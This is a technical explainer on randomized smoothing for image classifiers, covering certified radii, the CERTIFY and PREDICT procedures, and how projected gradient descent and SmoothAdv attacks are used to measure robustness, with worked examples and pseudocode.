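# Testing noise-smoothed image classifiers with projected gradient descent and SmoothAdv attacks

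## Smoothed classifiers, noise training and attacks

A smoothed classifier labels a picture by adding different random noise to many copies of it, running an ordinary neural network on each copy and returning the most common label. Researchers value this technique, called randomized smoothing, because for many pictures they can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label, a guarantee that ordinary networks lack. They also attack smoothed classifiers by searching for a small change that does alter the label and counting the pictures on which the search succeeds.

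The guarantee and the attack both concern adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an image x, usually too slight for a person to notice, that makes a classifier label x + δ wrongly. Anyone who wants to test or prove resistance to such changes first has to fix which changes count. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, do this by giving each image a set of allowed perturbations, and they choose a set that caps the change to every pixel separately (the l∞ norm). Work on Gaussian smoothing mostly uses the l2 norm instead, which is the ordinary straight-line length of the change:

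‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

Here d is the number of pixel values in the image. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of l2 length 1.0 can shift one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. This comparison, like most of the methods below, comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

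### The vote

The ordinary network is the base classifier, f. It takes an image and returns a label. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f is most likely to give once Gaussian noise is in the image:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest, with noise drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Noise is drawn independently for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ. It is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical l2 length of about 28, more than fifty times that of a perturbation of length 0.5. Cohen and colleagues offer this difference in size as an intuition for why smoothing works, since the random noise swamps the much smaller deliberate change.

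Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so g can only be estimated by sampling. The procedure PREDICT estimates g's label by running f on n noisy copies of the image (the prediction votes) and comparing the counts for the two most common labels. It uses a two-sided binomial test to check whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the gap between them. If so, PREDICT abstains. Otherwise it returns the most common label. The test's failure rate α is commonly 0.001.

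Suppose n = 100 and only two labels receive votes. PREDICT abstains on a 60 to 40 split, which has a p-value of about 0.057, but returns the winning label on a 70 to 30 split, which has a p-value below 0.0001. With 1,000 votes, a 600 to 400 split is enough for it to return the winning label. More votes therefore mean fewer abstentions. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues measured abstention on 12% of test images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000 (at σ = 0.25).

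The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than g's is guaranteed to be at most α, but PREDICT can still return a wrong label when g is wrong. In the same ImageNet test with 100 votes, it returned the true label on 65% of images and g's wrong label on another 23%. Increasing the votes to 10,000 raised the share of correct labels only to 69%, because most of the earlier abstentions were on images that g mislabels.

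### The certified radius

Let pA be the probability that f gives the winning label under noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same label for every perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, for example, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 nine times in ten. Take σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. No perturbation with an l2 length under 0.64 can change the label of this image, whatever method the attacker uses to find it.

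The proof works by asking how bad f could possibly be. With two classes, all one knows is that f gives the winning label to 90% of the noisy copies around x. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers consistent with the 90%, the one that loses the most votes under this move is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the whole losing region on the side towards which δ points. Under that worst classifier the winning label keeps a share of

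Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

of the votes. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves at least 75%, and the share reaches one half exactly at 0.64. Any real network with the same pA does at least as well. The formula therefore needs no assumption about the architecture of f or about its training, which is why smoothing scales to networks that other proof methods cannot handle. Cohen and colleagues also show that the formula cannot be improved without further knowledge of f: for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same pA and pB makes g change its label.

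Since pA and pB are unknown in practice, a second procedure, CERTIFY, uses conservative estimates of them. It first draws a small batch of noisy copies (100 in the paper) to guess the winning label. It then draws a fresh batch, usually of 100,000, counts how often that label appears, and computes a lower confidence bound on pA. The second batch is fresh because the label may have won the first partly by luck. For pB, CERTIFY uses one minus the bound on pA, which is the most the runner-up could have. The formula then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(lower bound on pA). If the bound is not above one half, CERTIFY abstains.

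Using a lower bound on pA reduces the certified radius, especially when the sample is small. At σ = 0.5, if 90 of 100 copies get the winning label, the lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.775 and the certified radius about 0.38. With 90,000 of 100,000, the radius is 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound stays a little below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Certification is also slow. On 2019 hardware, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while PREDICT with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds.

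### Noise training

Noise training, also called noise augmentation, means adding Gaussian noise to the training images while keeping their labels, so that the base classifier learns from the same kind of noisy images it will later classify for the vote. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) emphasises that this step is separate from smoothing, because one can smooth a network trained without noise, or train a network with noise and use it without a vote.

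### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to look for an adversarial perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues argued is the strongest attack that relies only on gradients. The attacker needs full access to the network but changes only the image, not the weights. The attacker picks a loss, typically the cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label), and changes the pixels in the direction that raises it. Despite the name, this is gradient ascent on the loss, which is the same as descent on its negative.

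For an attack of magnitude ε in the l2 norm, the steps are these:

1. Start with δ = 0, or with a random point inside the ball of radius ε around the image.
2. Compute the gradient h of the loss with respect to the pixels, at the current image x + δ.
3. Divide h by its own l2 length, which keeps the direction and discards the size.
4. Add η times this direction to δ, where η is the step size.
5. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without turning it. This is the projection.
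6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of steps T, then give x + δ to the classifier.

In one line, with the projection written out:

δ_new = proj(δ + ηh/‖h‖₂), where proj(z) = εz / max(ε, ‖z‖₂)

An example with two pixels shows how the projection works. Let ε = 0.5 and η = 0.1, and suppose δ has reached (0.3, 0.4), whose length is exactly 0.5. If the gradient is (6, 0), normalising it gives (1, 0), and the step moves δ to (0.4, 0.4). This has length 0.57, which is outside the ball, so the projection multiplies it by 0.5/0.57 to give about (0.35, 0.35). The perturbation is still at its maximum length, but the step has increased the change to the first pixel, where the loss rises faster, and reduced the change to the second.

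Step 3 normalises the gradient because gradients vary enormously in size. When a network is very confident, the loss around the image can be almost flat, and a raw gradient step would barely change the image. With normalisation, every step has length η. In the l∞ version given by Mądry and colleagues, the attacker uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so all pixels with a nonzero gradient move by the same amount, and the projection keeps each pixel within its own limit. The l2 version lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few influential pixels. Results for the two norms are not interchangeable, even when ε has the same value.

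These steps leave open which classifier's loss the attacker raises. Base PGD uses the base classifier's loss on the image itself and ignores the smoothing. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which lowers the probability of the correct label averaged over m noisy copies of the image. The two attacks differ only in the gradient used in step 2.

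### Three kinds of accuracy

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. An abstention by a smoothed classifier counts as a failure in this measure and the other two.

Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack has altered them. Gao and colleagues call it adversarial accuracy, and Salman and colleagues call it empirical accuracy. The number is meaningful only when the attack is specified, because a weak model tested with a careless search can score the same 40% at ε = 0.5 as a strong model tested with a thorough one.

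Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct label with a radius of at least r. It is measured without running an attack. The figure is approximate because each certificate has a chance of up to α of being false. Cohen and colleagues derived a lower bound that corrects for this, and on ImageNet it was nearly identical to the uncorrected figure.

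On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 they report the following certified accuracies:

| Radius r | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% |

The value at r = 0 is the natural accuracy of the smoothed classifier. The final drop from 25% to 0% occurs because, with 100,000 samples and σ = 0.25, CERTIFY cannot return a radius above about 0.95 for any image. The value at r = 1.0 would be 0% even if the model were perfectly robust there.

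### Magnitude and effort

Papers use "a stronger attack" to mean two different things. Gao and colleagues choose larger values of ε for MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, because they say such images generally need stronger attacks. They are referring to attack magnitude, or how far the attacker may move the image. Salman and colleagues write that their attack gets stronger as the number of noise samples m increases, with ε fixed, so in their usage strength means attack effort, or how hard the attacker searches within the allowed distance.

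Magnitude is the single number ε. Raising it gives the attacker a larger ball of images that contains the smaller one, so accuracy against a perfect attacker can only fall or stay the same. A model that scores 60% at ε = 0.25 and 30% at ε = 1.0 may have been tested equally well at both, because the two scores measure resistance to attacks of different magnitudes.

An attack's effort depends on the number of steps T, the step size η, the number of restarts from different random points and, for SmoothAdv, the number of noise samples m. Extra effort can bring the measured accuracy down towards the accuracy that a perfect attacker would leave at the given ε, but it doesn't change that underlying accuracy. If doubling the steps lowers the measured accuracy at a fixed ε from 60% to 45%, the model has not become weaker. The 60% was too high because the shorter search missed adversarial examples.

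The step size and number of steps can keep an attack from reaching the full radius ε. An attacker who starts at the original image and takes 20 steps of size 0.1 travels at most a distance of 2, so raising ε from 2 to 4 doesn't change the attack. A paper that used these steps with ε = 4 would report accuracy at magnitude 4 after testing only perturbations of magnitude 2 or less.

The defender, rather than the attacker, sets the number of prediction votes n. With fewer votes, the smoothed classifier abstains more often, and every abstention lowers the score. A report of accuracy under attack therefore has to give n alongside ε and the effort settings.

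### Attacking a model that already carries a proof

If CERTIFY returns a radius of 0.64, searching for an adversarial perturbation of length 0.5 is pointless, except to check for bugs in the code or for the small chance that the certificate is false. Attacks are mostly useful for perturbations larger than the certified radius, where the proof gives no guarantee.

The true safe distance can be much larger than R, because R is computed for the worst base classifier with a given pA and the actual network is rarely that bad. Cohen and colleagues show that the gap has no limit, using a classifier whose inputs are single numbers instead of images. Let σ = 1, and let f return −1 for inputs between −0.61 and 0.61 and +1 everywhere else. At the input 0, noise lands outside that interval about 54% of the time, so the vote is +1 and the formula certifies a radius of only 0.1. Moving the input away from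 0 raises that percentage, so the vote is +1 everywhere and no perturbation can change it.

Nobody knows how large this slack is for a real network. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against a perfect attacker, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so running the attack narrows the range. At radii beyond CERTIFY's limit, such as r = 1.0 in the table above, the lower bound is zero and only the attack provides information.

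Another reason to measure accuracy under attack is to compare smoothed models with networks trained with noise but used without the vote. These networks have no certified radius from smoothing, so certified accuracy is not a usable comparison. Gao and colleagues needed accuracy under attack to separate the contribution of noise training from that of smoothing.

Smoothed classifiers also have a weakness inside the certified radius R. The proof covers the ideal classifier g, which returns the most probable label however small its lead, but users run PREDICT, which abstains without a clear lead. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker may find a perturbation slightly shorter than R that leaves the correct label with barely more than half the votes. The certificate still holds because g returns the same label, but PREDICT will abstain most of the time.

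## What accuracy under attack can and cannot show

The true robust accuracy of a smoothed classifier at radius r is the share of test images that g labels correctly under every perturbation of l2 length up to r. Nobody can measure it directly for a neural network, because each image has infinitely many perturbations to check. It lies between two figures that researchers can measure:

certified accuracy at r ≤ true robust accuracy at r ≤ accuracy under attack at ε = r

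The ordering holds image by image. If CERTIFY returns the correct label with a radius of at least r, no perturbation shorter than r changes that label, so the image also counts towards true robust accuracy, apart from the small chance α that the certificate is false. If g labels an image correctly under every allowed perturbation, it also does so under the one the attacker finds, although PREDICT may still abstain, in which case the image doesn't count as correct.

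Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and r is 0.5. CERTIFY proves 420 safe, and the attack leaves 400 with a wrong label, including those that g mislabels without any attack. The remaining 180 have neither a proof nor a counterexample, so the true robust accuracy is between 42% and 60%. A more thorough search might find counterexamples for some of the 180, and a better proof might cover others.

A successful attack shows that the classifier is not robust at that image, since anyone can run PREDICT on the altered picture and confirm the wrong label. When an attack fails, Cohen and colleagues note, one can conclude only that this specific attack was unable to find an adversarial perturbation. A missing certificate is also inconclusive, because conservative methods such as CERTIFY can fail to certify an image that is robust.

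Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, so it can't by itself show which of two models is more robust. If model A scores 60% under attack and model B scores 50%, B's true robust accuracy is at most 50%, but A's could be even lower. A's lead is certain only if its certified accuracy exceeds 50%. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues found that the certified accuracies of their best SmoothAdv-trained models were higher than the accuracies under attack of Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained models, so a stronger attack could only widen that lead.

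### Keeping the two figures comparable

The ordering applies only if both figures describe the same smoothed classifier on the same test images, with distances in the same units. Cohen and colleagues add noise to the original pixel values and then standardise the image, so their radii refer to the original scale. On CIFAR-10, standardising divides pixel values by about 0.2. A perturbation of length 0.5 on the standardised scale therefore has a length of only about 0.1 on the original scale, and would be a much easier test than one of length 0.5 on the original scale.

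Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy must also be calculated over the same samples to be comparable. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which applies smoothing to network traffic instead of images, reports robustness under attack only for samples the model classified correctly before the attack, but certified accuracy for all samples. The paper points out this mismatch. If a model has a natural accuracy of 80% and keeps three quarters of its correct answers under attack, the paper's method gives 75%, while accuracy under attack over the whole test set is 60%. If certified accuracy were 65%, the 75% would look fine and hide the impossible result that accuracy under attack is lower than certified accuracy, probably because of a bug.

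Certified accuracy also depends on the true labels, since a radius does not measure whether the prediction is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives every image a radius of 0.34. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, the certified accuracy up to that radius would be only 10%, as would the accuracy under any attack. The user of a deployed system does not have the true labels, as researchers do for a test set, and an image that an attacker has already altered may have a valid certificate for the wrong label.

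### Weak attack or loose certificate

A wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack may arise because the attack misses adversarial perturbations, because the certificate is smaller than the true safe distance, or both. The size of the gap doesn't show which. The network-traffic paper found a gap of up to 30 percentage points and attributed it to the small number of samples used for certification, 200 per input. That is plausible, but the attack was also indirect. It generated perturbations against a different model, built from decision trees, and then applied them to the smoothed classifier. A direct attack might have closed part of the gap. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret because the two accuracies have different denominators.

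Changing only the attack or only the certification is more informative, because it shows what contributes to the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. When Salman and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models with more noise samples per gradient, accuracy under attack fell towards the certified curve. The models and certificates stayed the same, so the part of the gap that closed had come from the weaker attack. Similarly, if rerunning CERTIFY with more samples raises certified accuracy, the earlier certified radii were too small.

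CERTIFY can also understate the radius because it counts every vote against the winner as a vote for a single rival. For example, if σ = 0.5, the winner has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 15%, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.23, but CERTIFY abstains because the winner has less than half. Cohen and colleagues observed that the votes against the winner usually go to one runner-up, so the understatement is typically small.

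Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) tried to recover this loss in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. The full formula requires confidence bounds for several classes at once. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the usual correction divides the permitted error α by 1,000, which makes each bound very conservative. Their method groups the unlikely classes together so that it needs fewer bounds. The certificates improved, but they concluded that better confidence intervals do not fully explain the gap between certified and measured robustness.

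### When the certificate is exact

There is no gap to explain when the base classifier is linear with two classes and the probabilities are known exactly. Such a classifier labels an input by the sign of wᵀx + b, so the boundary between the classes is flat. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so more than half of the noisy copies of x fall on the same side of the boundary as x. The vote therefore returns the same label as the base classifier for every input.

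The distance from x to the boundary is |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖₂. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry a copy across it, and that part has standard deviation σ. Hence

pA = Φ(|wᵀx + b| / (σ‖w‖₂))

and substituting this into R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) gives

R = |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖₂

For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. With w = (3, 4), b = −1 and x = (1, 0.5), for example, wᵀx + b is 4 and the distance is 4/5 = 0.8. The winning label gets about 94.5% of the votes at σ = 0.5 and about 78.8% at σ = 1, but the certified radius is 0.8 in both cases.

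An attacker can find a successful perturbation just beyond R by moving straight towards the boundary. In the example, projected gradient descent with steps of 0.1 crosses the boundary on the ninth step if ε is slightly above 0.8. Certified accuracy, true robust accuracy and accuracy under this attack would all be equal.

### Why a neural network can be robust beyond R

The worst-case classifier in the proof has a flat boundary, but a neural network's boundary need not be flat. The certificate does not account for the boundary's shape because it depends only on the vote probabilities, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the "black-box" property of smoothing. Two networks with the same vote probabilities at x therefore receive the same radius, even if one is far more robust.

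An alternative proof by Salman and colleagues bounds how much an attack can reduce the winning label's vote share. It converts that share, p, into a score z = Φ⁻¹(p), which is zero when the label has exactly half the votes. Moving the image by a distance d can lower this score by at most d/σ. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.9, the score starts at 1.28 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero before a distance of 0.64, which is the certified radius.

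A linear classifier's score falls at this maximum rate all the way to the boundary, but a neural network's score may fall more slowly, even in the attacker's best direction. If the average rate in the example were 1 instead of 2, the label would not change until a distance of 1.28, twice the certified radius. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the score rises as the input moves away from 0, so the label never changes.

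Delattre and colleagues enlarge the certificate by using information about the network. They assume a limit on how fast the base network's outputs change near the image, called a local Lipschitz constant, which rules out the abrupt worst-case boundary. They argue that networks trained with noise tend to have such a limit naturally. Establishing one for a particular network is difficult because computing the exact constant is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known), and the available bounds often take a lot of computation or are very loose.

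### Attacking ImageNet models beyond the certificate

Cohen and colleagues tested how far real networks depart from the worst case. They ran CERTIFY with α = 0.01 on a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each image that received the correct label and a radius R, they searched for an adversarial perturbation within 1.5R and then within 2R. Each search used 20 steps of projected gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 noise samples per step, for a total of 20,000 gradient evaluations.

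| Search radius | Share of certified images on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1.5R | 17% |
| 2R | 53% |

Against a two-class linear classifier, a competent attack would have succeeded on every image at 1.5R. The ImageNet result is far from that, but it still limits how loose the certificates can be, since the true safe distance is less than twice the certified one for at least 53% of these images. A success within 2R means that the correct label's score fell on average at half the maximum rate or faster, and a success within 1.5R means that it fell at two thirds of the maximum rate or faster.

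The images that survived are harder to interpret. Some of the 47% that survived at 2R may be robust well beyond that distance, while others may have adversarial perturbations that the search missed. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they did not optimise the attacker's real objective. They raised the network's average loss over noisy copies, whereas a misclassification requires some other class to get at least as many votes as the correct one. They describe effective attacks on smoothed classifiers as outside the scope of their paper. The 17% and 53% are therefore lower bounds on the share of images with an adversarial perturbation within the distances tested.

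The step settings may also have limited the attack. Twenty steps of 0.1 cover a distance of at most 2.0. With the paper's usual 100,000 samples, the largest radius R that CERTIFY could return in this experiment was about 0.98, so 2R was at most about 1.96. For images with the largest certificates, the attack could reach the edge of the allowed ball only by moving in an almost straight line.

These percentages leave out every image that the model mislabelled or could not certify, and the search distance varies with each image's R. They are therefore not accuracies under attack in the usual sense and cannot be compared with a result at a fixed magnitude such as ε = 0.5.

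### The sampling ceiling

The limit of about 3.8σ on certified radii comes from the lower bound that CERTIFY computes when the vote is unanimous. If the true probability of the winning label were p, all n noisy copies would agree with probability pⁿ. CERTIFY takes as its lower bound the value of p at which this probability equals the permitted error α:

pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n)

Putting this bound into the simplified formula gives the largest radius that CERTIFY can ever return:

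R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

At α = 0.001, the ceiling depends on the number of samples as follows:

| Samples n | Lower bound on pA if all agree | Ceiling | Ceiling at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the largest radius that can be certified. Certifying a radius of 5σ would require about 24 million noisy copies of an image, all classified the same way. At the ImageNet speed Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, that would take more than seven hours per image. Accepting a higher error rate also helps little, since raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 at 100,000 samples increases the maximum radius only from 3.81σ to 3.91σ. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized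 Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a general trade-off between wrongly claiming robustness, wrongly denying it and the number of samples.

Certified accuracy is zero by construction at radii above the ceiling, so its gap from accuracy under attack gives no information about the model there. Certifying at a larger σ raises the ceiling but changes the smoothed classifier, so the new certificate is not a lower bound for the old model.

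The limit on certified radius can also be used to check published figures. Cohen and colleagues' summary table for ImageNet lists a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 for a model with σ = 0.5. Their standard settings allow a radius of at most 1.91 at that noise level, so either the table gives the wrong σ for that row or they used more samples than they state.

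## Choosing what the attack should target

Projected gradient descent moves an image in whatever direction raises a chosen loss, so the loss has to match the classifier under test. Researchers have used three losses against smoothed classifiers. In the formulas below, F(x)_y is the probability that the base network's softmax layer gives to the correct label y, u is a random draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and E is the average over all such draws.

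| Attack | Loss that the attacker raises |
|---|---|
| Base PGD | −log F(x + δ)_y |
| Averaged loss | E[−log F(x + δ + u)_y] |
| SmoothAdv | −log E[F(x + δ + u)_y] |

Cohen and colleagues used the averaged loss for their ImageNet attack, following a 2018 paper by Li and colleagues. Salman and colleagues got SmoothAdv by swapping the order of the logarithm and the average. They print the averaged loss next to the SmoothAdv loss and label the averaged loss's solution "wrong".

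Nobody can compute E exactly for a neural network, so the attacker estimates it from m noisy copies at each step. The SmoothAdv attack then looks like this:

```
SmoothAdv(F, x, y, σ, ε, η, T, m):
    δ = 0
    repeat T times:
        draw u_1, ..., u_m from N(0, σ²I)
        for each i: p_i = F(x + δ + u_i)_y
        J = −log((p_1 + ... + p_m) / m)
        h = gradient of J with respect to δ
        δ = δ + η · h / ‖h‖₂
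        if ‖δ‖₂ > ε: δ = ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂
    return x + δ
```

PREDICT then labels the returned image using fresh noise. An attack on the averaged loss instead replaces the line for J with J = −(log p_1 + ... + log p_m)/m. Base PGD leaves out the noise and uses J = −log F(x + δ)_y. For 20 steps, base PGD takes 20 gradient evaluations, while each of the other two attacks takes 2,560 at m = 128.

### Attacking the network without the noise

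Base PGD searches for a perturbed image x + δ that the network mislabels without added noise. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over the network's labels for noisy copies of that image, and in thousands of dimensions Gaussian noise almost always places those copies far from x + δ. Base PGD can therefore change the vote only if a direction that raises the loss at the noiseless image also raises it at most of the noisy copies.

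In the one-dimensional example from the first section, the smoothed classifier's vote is +1 everywhere, although the base classifier returns −1 near 0. If the true label at 0 is +1, PGD on the base classifier succeeds before taking a step, but no perturbation can make the smoothed classifier wrong.

Base PGD has the right target when the network is used without a vote. It also takes little compute and is still a useful check on smoothed models, since any image it finds that PREDICT mislabels is a valid counterexample.

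### What moving the logarithm does

The averaged loss and SmoothAdv use the same noisy copies but combine their gradients differently. Let p_i be the correct-label probability on copy i, and let h_i be the gradient of that copy's own loss, −log p_i. By the chain rule,

h_i = −∇p_i / p_i, and therefore ∇p_i = −p_i h_i

where ∇p_i is the gradient of the probability with respect to the pixels. The gradient of the averaged loss is the plain mean of the copies' loss gradients:

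(h_1 + ... + h_m) / m

Differentiating the SmoothAdv loss, −log((p_1 + ... + p_m)/m), gives

−(∇p_1 + ... + ∇p_m) / (p_1 + ... + p_m) = (p_1h_1 + ... + p_mh_m) / (p_1 + ... + p_m)

This is a weighted mean in which copy i has weight p_i/(p_1 + ... + p_m). A copy that the network already confidently mislabels has almost no weight.

Take three noisy copies with correct-label probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.01:

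| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-label probability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| The copy's own loss | 0.11 | 0.51 | 4.61 |
| Weight in the averaged loss | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Weight in SmoothAdv | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The averaged loss is (0.11 + 0.51 + 4.61)/3 = 1.74, and copy 3 contributes 88% of it. SmoothAdv computes the loss from the mean probability, 0.503, which gives −log 0.503 = 0.69.

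These weights multiply gradients that also differ in size. Suppose there are only two classes, and the margin is the correct label's raw score minus its rival's. A small reduction in a copy's margin raises its loss by 1 − p_i times that reduction, so the loss gradient is small for a copy that is confidently classified correctly and large for one that is already misclassified. If the pixels affect all three margins equally strongly, the averaged loss puts 7% of the total push on copy 1, 27% on copy 2 and 66% on copy 3. Under SmoothAdv, the push is proportional to p_i(1 − p_i), which is largest at p_i = 0.5. The shares become 26%, 71% and 3%, so SmoothAdv works mainly on copy 2, whose vote is the easiest to change.

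Suppose the attacker can lower either copy 3's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 or copy 2's from 0.6 to 0.4, but not both.

| | Averaged loss | SmoothAdv loss | Votes for the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.74 | 0.69 | 2 of 3 |
| Copy 3 falls to 0.001 | 2.51 | 0.69 | 2 of 3 |
| Copy 2 falls to 0.4 | 1.88 | 0.83 | 1 of 3 |

An attacker who maximizes the averaged loss chooses the first change, which pushes an already misclassified copy slightly further from the correct class without changing the majority vote. An attacker using SmoothAdv chooses the second, which changes the vote's outcome.

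The averaged loss can never be smaller than the SmoothAdv loss, by Jensen's inequality, because −log is convex (it curves upwards). Cohen and colleagues use the same inequality to justify training on noisy images. A defender wants the negative log of the average probability to be low, and this training lowers an upper bound on it. The inequality doesn't help an attacker in the same way, because raising an upper bound need not raise the quantity it bounds, as the first change in the table shows.

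When m = 1, both losses reduce to −log p_1, and the single copy has a weight of 1. The two losses also give the same gradient when all the copies have equal probabilities. The choice between them matters only when the attacker uses several copies per step and their probabilities differ, as they usually do near the point where the vote changes.

Using more noise samples does not fix the averaged loss. Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 per step, which gave them an accurate gradient for a loss that does not measure the vote. It is hard to tell how much this weakened their attack. Salman and colleagues write that Cohen and colleagues found such attacks ineffective, but they did not test the averaged loss themselves. They compared SmoothAdv only with base PGD and with another way of estimating the gradient. The two papers' results also can't be compared directly, because Cohen and colleagues ran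 their attack on ImageNet at distances that depended on each image's certificate, while Salman and colleagues ran theirs on CIFAR-10 at fixed distances. The case against the averaged loss therefore rests mostly on the derivation above, which is convincing, and less on measurement.

### Probabilities in place of votes

SmoothAdv doesn't quite attack the vote either. Each noisy copy of the image counts as one vote, whether the network gives its top label a probability of 51% or 99%, so the share of votes for the correct label is an average of ones and zeros. A tiny change to the pixels almost never changes a copy's vote. The gradient of each vote is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and gradient descent can't use the vote share directly.

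Salman and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing each vote with the softmax probability F(x + δ + u)_y, which changes smoothly. In an appendix, they derive the same attack from the votes by multiplying the network's raw scores by a number β before applying softmax. As β grows, the probabilities approach ones and zeros, and their average approaches the true vote share. Setting β = 1 gives the network's ordinary probabilities, which yields SmoothAdv.

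A larger β brings the attack's objective closer to the real target but makes it harder to optimise. With two classes, raising β from 1 to 10 raises the correct-class probability for one noisy copy from 0.6 to 0.98, and a small change in that copy's margin still has a noticeable effect. For a copy that starts at 0.9, the same increase in β reduces the effect from 0.09 per unit of margin to less than 0.00000001. If all the copies are clearly correct at the start, the attacker begins with a gradient close to zero. Salman and colleagues leave open whether some value above 1 would improve the attack.

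The average probability and the vote can point to different winners. Suppose again that there are two classes:

- With probabilities of 0.99, 0.45 and 0.45, the average is 0.63, but the correct label loses the vote by 2 to 1.
- With 0.55, 0.55 and 0.01, the average is 0.37, but the correct label wins by 2 to 1.

An attacker who stops when the average falls below one half would therefore miss some successes and count some failures as successes. The only way to tell whether the attack worked is to run PREDICT on the altered image. Salman and colleagues report that images found with the soft version also tend to fool the hard vote.

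SmoothAdv also doesn't account for which wrong label gains when the correct label loses probability. If the correct label has 40% of the votes and four wrong labels have 15% each, the smoothed classifier still returns the correct label. An attacker would do better to concentrate the lost votes on one wrong label. In practice this may make little difference, because Cohen and colleagues observed that the votes against the winner usually go to a single runner-up.

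### Estimating the gradient from a few copies

The pseudocode estimates the SmoothAdv gradient with a plug-in estimator, which replaces the true average in the formula with a sample average. If the network is smooth, the estimate converges to the true gradient as the number of samples grows. With few samples it is biased, meaning that its average over many repetitions differs from the true gradient, because the logarithm of a sample average does not, on average, equal the logarithm of the true average.

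Consider an image for which each noisy copy has a correct-label probability of either 0.9 or 0.01, with equal chance. The true average is 0.455, and the true SmoothAdv loss is 0.79. The plug-in estimate of this loss, averaged over many draws, is too high:

| Noise samples m | Mean of the estimated loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.36 |
| 2 | 1.57 |
| 8 | 0.87 |
| No limit | 0.79 |

When m = 1, the value is exactly the averaged loss, so an estimate from few copies is biased towards that loss. The bias shrinks as m grows.

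The bias does less harm to projected gradient descent than these figures suggest. The plug-in gradient is the sum of the −∇p_i divided by the sum of the p_i. Dividing by m instead gives an unbiased estimate of the direction in which the average probability falls. The two differ only by a positive factor, and the attack discards the gradient's length before taking a step, so both move the image to the same place for any given batch of noise.

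The remaining error is in the direction, which is estimated from only m copies, and it is worst at m = 1. Since every step has length η, a single copy with a probability of 0.01 moves the image as far as one with 0.6. The weights in SmoothAdv can only balance copies against one another within a step. This may help explain why Salman and colleagues found SmoothAdv with one sample weaker than base PGD.

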